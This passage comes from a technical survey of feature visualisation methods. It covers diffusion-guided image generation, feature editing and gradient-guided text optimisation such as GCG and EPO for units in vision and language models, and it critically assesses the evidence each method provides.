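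Zhou and colleagues also compare reweighting with a cut-off, which keeps every image above some activation and discards the rest. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves 90% courts and 10% balls, but raising it to 1 leaves only balls. They criticise cut-offs for this instability and for favouring images just above the threshold. They also prove that, for the same average activation, reweighting never gives a larger divergence from natural images than a cut-off. The cut-off of 0.5 has an average activation of 1.4 and a divergence of 2.30, while reweighting reaches the same average with β ≈ 0.72 and a divergence of 0.64. However, the divergence is lower largely because 62% of the reweighted images are landscapes, which have nothing to do with the unit.

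### The guided denoising step

EnergyDPS draws images from the reweighted distribution by changing how a diffusion model removes noise. During training, such a model learns from noisy versions of real images,

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_i}\, \epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and ε is random noise. The number $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 1 for small $i$ and close to 0 for large $i$, when almost only noise remains. Generation starts at the noisy end and works backwards. At each step, the model estimates $u(x_i)$, the direction in which the noisy image would become more typical, and uses it to predict the clean image:

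$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_i + (1 - \bar\alpha_i)\, u(x_i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}.$$

It then mixes this prediction with the current image and adds a little new noise, which gives the next, slightly cleaner image $x'_{i-1}$. EnergyDPS adds one term:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i \beta \, \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0).$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The network under study receives the predicted clean image, since its activations for an image full of noise would be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. The gradient passes back through this network and then through the diffusion model to the noisy image. Neither network needs further training, so the same diffusion model can generate images for thousands of features.

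Suppose an image has one pixel, whose natural values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so $u(x_i) = -x_i$ at every noise level, and let the activation be $s(x) = 3x$. If $\bar\alpha_i$ = 0.25 and the noisy pixel is 1, the predicted clean value is (1 − 0.75)/0.5 = 0.5. A change in the noisy pixel changes the prediction by half as much, so the gradient of the activation with respect to the noisy pixel is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With $\zeta_i\beta$ = 0.1, the guidance raises the next value by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

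The guidance is exact in this example but not in general. An exact method would average $e^{\beta s(x_0)}$ over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, but EnergyDPS uses the activation of a single predicted image. If the noisy image could equally well have come from a tennis ball or a landscape, the prediction is a blend of the two, which may hardly activate the unit. The guidance would then be weak where exact guidance would strongly favour the ball. Zhou and colleagues' proof that the sampler draws from $q$ applies to the exact calculation, which they say their own step approximates.

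Zhou and colleagues make two practical choices that change the target further. They define a feature's activation as 0.3 times its maximum over all positions plus 0.7 times the average of its positive values, because this gave more stable results and fewer repetitive textures than the maximum alone. They also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a cap, so beyond that point a higher activation no longer makes an image more likely, although it should under the formula.

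### What maxima and prompts can miss

Zhou and colleagues argue that the image with the highest score may be very unlike the images that hold most of the probability. Consider a 32 × 32 colour image whose 3,072 values are independent random numbers with mean 0, which stands for mid-grey, and variance 1. The most probable image is uniformly grey and, treated as a vector, has length 0, but a random draw almost always has a length close to √3072, or about 55. By a bound they derive, the probability of a length below half the typical one is at most $e^{-9d/64}$ for $d$ values, which for this image is less than $10^{-187}$.

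The argument applies to feature visualisation because maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. That image can be as unusual for the distribution as the grey image is for random noise. A penalty such as total variation therefore acts as a prior itself, because it gives smooth images higher probability.

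This shows that a maximum can be atypical, but an atypical image can still be informative. For a unit that adds up weighted pixels, the image of a given length that activates it most is proportional to the weights, so it describes the unit completely, which no typical photograph does. The proof is also about Gaussian noise, and doesn't show how far the maxima of real units are from typical images. Zhou and colleagues add a simulation with two-dimensional points in place of images, in which regularised optimisation departed much further from the prior than EnergyDPS did. But their regulariser rewarded points for being higher up, which has no connection with the prior, so the simulation is a poor guide to regularisers designed to make images look natural.

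For one sparse feature of DINOv3, images that EnergyDPS generated at lower activations showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball was always prominent and the surroundings varied more. A single image generated to maximise the activation would have shown the ball but might have missed the court. The court's role is less clear, because the diffusion model has learned that courts and balls often appear together in photographs. Replacing the court in real photographs with another background would show how much it contributes to the activation.

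Their argument against prompts is also mathematical. If $q^*$ is the reweighted distribution with average activation $m$, then any distribution $q$ with at least the same average activation satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*).$$

If no prompt can produce $q^*$, prompted images therefore have to depart further from natural images to reach the same activation. The inequality holds for any restriction on the images, and the extra divergence is zero if some prompt does produce $q^*$. Only experiments can show how much prompts lose in practice. Zhou and colleagues, who developed a competing method, applied DEXTER and DiffExplainer to internal features. On a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best images reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached high activations,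 but its images often showed different things from the photographs that activated the same feature.

### The test on DINOv3

For their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder on an intermediate layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3 and chose 100 sparse features at random from those with high activations. For each feature, they made four images with each of three methods: EnergyDPS, MACO (which optimises only the phases of an image's waves) and DiffExplainer. They tuned each method to roughly match the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. The average activations were 16.20 for EnergyDPS, 16.51 for MACO and 15.34 for DiffExplainer, so differences in activation are unlikely to explain the results.

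In a pilot study, four people and two AI models saw a grid of the four images for a feature, without the name of the method. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly they could see it, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very clearly).

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
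| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

Zhou and colleagues report average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these match the averages of only the first three people's scores. With the fourth person included, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. EnergyDPS still comes first, but MACO is ahead of DiffExplainer instead of slightly behind it.

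All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but one rated it only 0.13 points above MACO and another 2.55 points above. With so few raters, the average depends heavily on how each one used the scale. The written descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

The ratings measure whether four images share a visible concept, but don't test whether the feature responds to that concept. If a feature responds to a curved edge and the diffusion model draws a bird's wing around it every time, the raters will see wings, give a high score and write similar descriptions. To test the explanation, the raters would have to use the images to predict which new photographs activate the feature.

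Methods that draw their images from a diffusion model have an advantage on automatic measures of picture quality such as QualiCLIP and NRQM, whether or not the images explain the feature. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49. In a later layer of DINOv3, the QualiCLIP scores of EnergyDPS and MACO were practically equal.

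EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most activated a feature took over an hour, although a single pass could in principle record the activations of many features.

### Same activation, different pictures

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much an image can change while a feature's activation stays nearly the same. They added a second target to EnergyDPS that rewarded images for matching the caption of an underwater photograph of a great white shark. Across four images, the match with the caption rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed completely, while the sparse feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. When they instead rewarded similarity to a particular reference image, the pictures became more and more like that image, again at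 nearly the same activation.

They object to methods that also aim for a class or a caption, because a second target changes what the picture explains. The same reasoning applies to the prior, which is also a second target because the logarithm of the reweighted distribution is $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ plus a constant. If an image with a shark and an image without one activate the feature equally, the diffusion model alone determines which one appears.

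Looking for what several images have in common is one way to find the feature's own contribution. This removes details that vary with the starting noise, but not details the diffusion model tends to add, such as grass under animals. Repeating the experiment with a different diffusion model tests for these added details. Zhou and colleagues did this with a model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they accept that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. However, quality scores don't measure whether the two models gave the same picture of what a feature responds to. Patterns that appear with both models would be better evidence about the feature than those that appear with only one.

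There is also evidence that the pictures depend on the unit, not only on the prior. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to make images for 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse features. GPT-5.4 gave the neurons an average score of 2.24 and the sparse features 2.90. It scored 28% of the neurons above 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. Both sets of images came from the same diffusion model, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

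Strong guidance can also move the images away from the prior. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths, with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2. They compared each set with unguided images using KID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images. KID was 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 as the strength increased, compared with only 0.3 between two sets of unguided images. The guidance changed the images, but we can't tell from KID whether it added what the feature responds to or just made them less natural.

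As with MACO, a realistic prior can hide a fault. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. A diffusion model trained on photographs is unlikely to generate a texture that never occurs in them, even if the network responds strongly to it.

### Visualising sparse features inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the network under study. Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised sparse features in one layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on images in 50 artistic styles. The features came from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer.

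The same layer runs at every stage of noise removal, and a feature may have a different role at each. The stages, called time steps, are numbered from 1 to 1,000, with more noise at higher numbers. Visualising a feature at every time step would produce 1,000 pictures. To choose a few time steps for each feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the model on its training set and recorded the 20 most active features at every time step. They counted how often each feature was among those 20 at each time step, then visualised the feature at up to three peaks in this count, at least 100 time steps apart.

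How often a feature is active doesn't determine how strongly an optimised image can activate it. For the feature that produced human figures, the activation reached 6.7 at time step 621, the peak where the feature was least often among the top 20, but only 3.4 at 381 and 1.8 at 121. For one raw channel, optimisation produced butterfly shapes at time step 1 but noise at 181 and 401, so a picture from one time step can't represent the whole process.

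Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimise the latent $z$ directly, because backpropagating through the compression network as well would be about ten times slower and would add checkerboard patterns. At time step $t$, the model expects a certain amount of noise, so they can add it afresh before each forward pass:

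$$z_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The network receives a noisy copy of the latent, while the latent being optimised stays clean. The noise improved some pictures and made others worse, so the search was run both with and without it, and the better-looking result was kept. As a result, the published pictures are somewhat clearer than those a fixed procedure would produce.

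Most of the decoder's latent values lie between −3 and 3 in normal use, and values outside this range give oversaturated colours. One penalty discourages these values by adding the average of max(0, |*z*| − 3)² to the loss. Values within the range contribute nothing, and a value of 4 contributes 1 before averaging. For sparse features, a second penalty keeps the mean of the latent near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. The search also uses small random transformations and weakens the high frequencies in the gradient.

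None of this was enough when the search started from random noise. In a test with six raw channels and six sparse features, every such search ended in noise. The searches that worked began, as with the diagonal feature described earlier, from an image generated with the target strengthened. At each time step $t$ where the feature is normally active, the researchers add its direction $d$ to the layer's activations $F_t$:

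$$F_t \leftarrow F_t + \gamma\, f_{\max}\, d,$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the highest activation of the feature in the dataset at that time step. They set γ to 500 for sparse features and 50 for raw channels.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski found one clear case of a misleading starting image. While they were choosing γ, a weak setting produced a house-like shape for one raw channel. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed, so it came from the seed, not the channel. This comparison would also be useful for finished visualisations. If a search for the diagonal feature started from the human-figure feature's starting image and still produced diagonal strokes, the starting image could not explain them.

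The comparison with raw channels is not fully controlled. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute any difference in clarity to the sparse autoencoder, but they also used different starting strengths and penalties for the two kinds of target, and chose these settings by eye. For one sparse feature, weak regularisation gave a muddy texture like a crowd, while stronger random transformations gave a cable-like shape that matched the feature's dataset examples. They suggest that the transformations helped the search escape an uninterpretable local maximum. Even so, a match is weaker evidence when researchers have tried several settings and kept the one that looked best.

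### Editing a photograph instead of generating one

A generative model's contribution is easier to separate when there are two pictures to compare. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a photograph and change one sparse feature of a vision transformer. If $h$ is the vector for a patch, $z_k$ the activation of feature $k$ and $w_k$ its direction, the new vector is

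$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k.$$

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is most active. The edited vectors pass through the last layer of the transformer, and a decoder trained to reconstruct images turns the result into a picture. Any blur or colour shift that the decoder adds to every picture appears in both the edited and unedited versions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The decoder may still add details that usually accompany the change.

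For one bird feature, the most and least activating photographs suggested that it might respond to pale tail feathers, but also to the pose of the tail or to a bird in flight. Editing pictures to strengthen the feature turned the tail white, which supports the idea that it responds to colour.

Gu and colleagues then ran a prediction test, which the DINOv3 study lacked. They gave the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The test covered four datasets and two vision models, with 1,000 features per benchmark and five pairs of photographs per feature. Adding edited pictures to strongly and weakly activating photographs improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. For bird photographs and DINOv3, accuracy rose from 73.0%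 to 74.8%. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where it fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. The edited pictures added some information about the features, but far less than the weakly activating photographs did.

When Gu and colleagues checked their edits, patch features had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which they changed indirectly through a combination of patch features. So a picture labelled as showing more of a patch feature may show less of it, and only measuring the activation again can reveal the mistake.

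## Optimising text for units in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and all later layers work with these lists. In BERT, an early language model, the vocabulary has 30,522 tokens and each embedding has 768 numbers. Gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a token gradually, because a small step along the gradient with respect to the token's embedding leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

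### Points that match no word

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) ignored this restriction to see where the search would end. They optimised a one-token input for each of 924 neurons in BERT, over 5,000 steps and without a regulariser. They also ran every word in the vocabulary through the model. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.28.

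The optimised points were far from every word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Replacing an optimised point with the nearest word doesn't solve the problem, because for 99.7% of the neurons that word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words reveal only about 3% of what a neuron can do, and that explaining neurons by words may therefore be misleading. But BERT never receives these in-between points in normal use, so much of the extra activation may be equivalent to the noise in unregularised images. The experiment also allowed only one word at a time, so it doesn't show how strongly a phrase could activate the same neurons.

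Another approach starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and forces the mixture towards a single token during the search. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) did this with the Gumbel-softmax trick in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. In a small model of language and images, their optimised inputs produced higher activations than the text found by a simple search through a large collection. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that a later attempt on BERT failed.

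### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

More recent methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest which ones to try. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. Multiplication has a derivative, so backpropagation can continue to the one-hot vector and give a number for every token in the vocabulary, including those that aren't in the text. If $E_b$ is the embedding of token $b$, $v$ is the embedding now at that position and $a$ is the unit's activation, the number for $b$ is

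$$g_b = E_b \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial v}.$$

Replacing the current token $c$ with $b$ should then change the activation by about $g_b - g_c$. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to choose substitutions in text. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible single-token substitution. For a 12-token text and BERT's vocabulary, measuring these effects exactly would take about 366,000 forward passes.

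The estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new token. In image optimisation, a researcher can take smaller steps when this assumption fails, but substituting a token always covers the whole distance between two embeddings. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the activation is $a(v) = 6v_1 + 2v_2 - v_1^2$, and the current token is "lake", at (1, 1). The gradient there is (4, 2).

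| Token | Embedding | $g_b$ | Estimated change | Activation | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake (current) | (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| river | (5, −1) | 18 | +12 | 3 | −4 |
| stream | (2, 3) | 14 | +8 | 14 | +7 |
| pond | (1, 2) | 8 | +2 | 9 | +2 |

"River" ranks first but lowers the activation, while the second-ranked "stream" doubles it. The activation rises with the first number only up to 3, and the first number for "river" is well above that. The gradient at "lake" contains no information about this limit, so the researcher has to run each promising candidate through the model.

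Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023) picks a position in the text, draws replacements at random from the highest-ranked tokens, tests each one with a forward pass and keeps the best.

*ADAPT* tested GCG's gradient ranking on 50 sparse features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among GCG's candidates that raised the activation, higher-ranked tokens were hardly more common than lower-ranked ones, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Many of the useful replacements drawn from the model's own predictions of likely tokens had poor gradient ranks. The most undervalued tokens were mainly punctuation and formatting. Using forward passes to reject bad candidates doesn't recover good ones that the ranking has already excluded.

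### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find more readable text. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, they maximise

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the text is predictable, and λ sets how heavily $H$ is weighted. Natural-image priors have a similar role in image optimisation. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (standard deviation 1.1), and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal text.

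The best λ differs from unit to unit, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps a population of eight texts, one for each value. In every round:

1. A backward pass for each text ranks the possible substitutions at every position.
2. Each text produces 32 variants. Each variant replaces one token, at a random position, with one of the 512 highest-ranked tokens for that position.
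3. A forward pass measures the activation and cross-entropy of all 256 variants.
4. For each λ, the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$ enters the next population. One variant can win several places.

The search runs for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it picks a λ at random, keeps only the best text for that value and rebuilds the population from it, which helps it escape local maxima.

The result is a Pareto frontier, the set of texts that no other text found in the search beats on both activation and fluency. The table shows four of the texts that EPO found for one neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The last three columns give $L_\lambda$ for three values of λ.

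| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 2.18 | **0.56** |
| MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un | 5.11 | 4.66 | 4.64 | **2.31** | 0.45 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.46 | 5.35 | 2.12 | −0.46 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.75 | 8.69 | **5.88** | 1.54 | −1.94 |

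All four texts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", which suggests that these tokens matter. But the texts come from a single run, in which new texts are derived from earlier ones, so some of the shared wording may have been carried over. Finding the same words in separate runs would be stronger evidence.

### Tests on Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO in January 2024 on logits, neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token. For the logit tests, the target was the logit of a chosen word minus the highest logit of any other token. They excluded texts containing that word, because the search would otherwise just repeat it. For "dog", EPO found "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" was the most likely next token. The text has a cross-entropy of 4.5, within the normal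 range.

One neuron in layer 10 was studied in more detail, with 60 runs starting from different random texts. Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and strongly to unusual combinations such as "ie example, if", which suggests that the separate effects of several phrases add up. Many unrelated texts also produced activations below 5, so the description "responds to examples" covers only the neuron's strongest responses.

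A single search can also be unreliable. Across the 60 runs, the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One reason is that EPO changes one token at a time. If a useful word consists of two tokens, adding only one may make the text less fluent without raising the activation, so the search never reaches the whole word.

For another neuron, in layer 3, EPO reached higher activations than dataset examples did, but the texts had no clear theme. They included words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending".

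The most systematic comparison with dataset examples used random directions in the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. EPO reached higher activations when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only EPO's texts with a cross-entropy below 6. EPO's advantage in this test therefore came from text unlike the Pile. For the "example" neuron, however, EPO found activations 1 to 1.5 units above those of dataset examples even at a cross-entropy of 4.

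### From neurons to sparse features

In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to sparse features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. For a GPT-2 feature that seems to respond to legalisation, the first attempt produced a mostly readable text that activated the feature more strongly than any example in 3 million tokens. They had thought that a Gemma feature responded to prohibitions, but changed their interpretation because the generated texts were mainly about meetings.

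The fluency term favoured a few odd fragments, such as "increa" and "secon", to which Gemma gave high probabilities at the start of a text, so they kept appearing there whatever the feature. Shabalin and colleagues fixed this by putting the usual opening of a chat in front of each text. Some texts also contained tokens that a feature makes the model more likely to predict next, though these tokens may not activate the feature themselves.

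They also searched for texts that activate two features at once, with activations $a$ and $b$. Maximising $a + b$ can produce a text that activates only one of them. They used a function that, leaving out small adjustments, is

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}.$$

If both activations are 5, this function gives 5,120, but if one is 10 and the other is 0, it gives only 10. *ADAPT* later used the same function on Gemma 2 2B. For a feature that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, the search produced a text containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. Some pairs had no text that activated both features, especially when each feature responded only to a few specific tokens.

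### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tasks for comparing these methods, along with two variants of EPO that let another model change many tokens at once.

- **EPO-Assist** gives the current texts and their scores to GPT-4o every 50 rounds. GPT-4o looks for patterns and writes new texts, which join the population.
- **EPO-Inpainting** intervenes every 15 rounds. It keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, replaces the rest.

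One task is to activate sparse features as strongly as possible. Graham and colleagues chose 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because text with lower values is often repetitive. Their upper limit is looser than the 6 used by Thompson and colleagues. The scores below are for 102 Gemma features, where 1 is the highest activation among the dataset examples.

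| Method | Average score | Features with a text in the range |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 75 |

No dataset example should score above 1, but one scored 35.38, so the reference activation for at least one feature must have been much too low. This may have inflated the other methods' averages too. Counting the features on which one method beats another avoids this problem. By that measure, EPO beat the dataset examples on about 95% of features. EPO-Inpainting had a much smaller advantage over EPO, winning on 60% of features and losing on 37%.

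The ranking of the methods also depends on the objective. When Graham and colleagues maximised the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest activation at any token, GCG beat EPO on 68% of features and beat EPO-Inpainting on 60%.

In the other main task, the methods rewrite one sentence of a short story to make a target word more likely than the original continuation. In one story, a hiker reaches a summit and is either "triumphant" or "injured". EPO made "injured" more likely with the sentence "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." GPT-4o, which was told the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories. EPO-Assist, whose helper model was not told the word, beat EPO on 68.8%, but its average improvement was slightly lower than EPO's (1.65 against 1.80). EPO-Assist also produced 1,597 texts within the fluency range, compared with 374 for EPO,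 so some of its wins may come from having more attempts to choose from.

A higher score didn't always mean a better story. When the target was "rash" in the sense of "hasty", EPO produced text about shingles, which made the skin-condition meaning more likely. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word into the sentence in 8, and EPO-Assist did so in 2.

Graham and colleagues also checked whether cross-entropy matches people's judgements of fluency. Five people rated 80 sentences from the story task, and their ratings followed cross-entropy closely (a rank correlation of 0.94). This supports using cross-entropy to measure fluency, but doesn't show that fluent texts explain a unit better.

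### Does fluent text explain a feature better?

*ADAPT* (February 2026) provides the main evidence on this question and introduces a search method of the same name. The method first builds texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them using both gradient-ranked substitutions and samples from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of texts separate so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. The fluency penalty is weak at first and increases later.

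On 486 sparse features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, whereas in ContextBench's main comparison EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. These two results are compatible because ContextBench excluded texts outside its fluency range, which removed most of GCG's output, while *ADAPT* compared activations regardless of fluency. *ADAPT* also gave GCG six independent texts, while EPO divided its six places among different fluency weights.

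When *ADAPT* added a fluency penalty to GCG, stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then rated texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Among plain GCG's texts, those with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). The raters scored ADAPT's texts significantly higher than GCG's.

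This is evidence that a more readable text isn't necessarily more informative. But the raters had already seen an explanation and dataset examples for each feature, so they judged whether a text matched a known pattern rather than whether they could have discovered it from the text. Also, only texts that resemble the dataset examples can get the top score, so a text that showed something absent from the examples could score lower.

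*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared optimised gibberish, which consists of rare tokens, with natural texts that lead to similar outputs. Simple classifiers could easily distinguish the two using the model's internal activations. An optimised text can therefore produce a familiar result while the rest of the network is in an unusual state, so a unit's high activation on such a text doesn't show that the unit works the same way in ordinary text.

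### Writing test sentences instead

A language model can also write natural sentences to test a feature's explanation, without using gradients. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a model the description of a sparse feature and asks for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly. *SAGE* (2025) does this over multiple rounds, testing several explanations against the feature's measured activations and refining them.

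Such sentences are easy to read, but a person or model must first think of the right explanation. In ContextBench, GPT-4o received the published description and the strongest dataset examples for each feature. One feature's description was misleading, and GPT-4o's texts activated that feature only weakly. The texts produced by the EPO methods, which were given no description, showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1".

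## Checks against natural images and living neurons

An optimised image or text can strongly activate a unit without showing how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs or sentences. Researchers can check for this by running optimised and ordinary inputs through the network and comparing the activations inside it.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

A good visualisation for the "cat" logit should contain typical features of cats, so it should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), using Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet. They chose logits because the class each one should respond to is known. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They took the photographs from ImageNet's validation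 set, leaving out any the network had misclassified.

For each pair of images, they measured the similarity of a layer's activations with Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations for each image from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). A visualisation's similarity score therefore doesn't fall merely because it activates the whole layer more strongly than a photograph does.

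The correlations need a baseline, since even two photographs of cats don't produce identical activations. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average similarity between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ the average between visualisations of a class and photographs of that class. The score for a layer is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

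If the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, for example, the score would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means that it resembles a cat photograph no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used a sample.

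The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But they expect a match in the middle and later layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts, and many of the middle layers showed no match.

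Part of the mismatch may come from where features appear, rather than which ones do. The comparison covers every channel at every position. Visualisations often repeat a motif across the whole image, while photographs tend to show one object near the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much position matters.

Any unfamiliar kind of image might also get a low score. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. But photographs from the same collection share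 whatever makes it unusual, whereas the main test compares visualisations with ordinary photographs. Comparing photographs with drawings of the same class would be a closer parallel.

The experiment covered one network, one kind of unit and one visualisation method, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. They also note that a misleading image can pass the check. If a unit responds only to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the image will activate much the same neurons as photographs of cows, and the score will not show that the cow is irrelevant. This matters for VITAL because it produces images that imitate the activations of photographs, and the check measures something close to that.

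### What a maximum can establish

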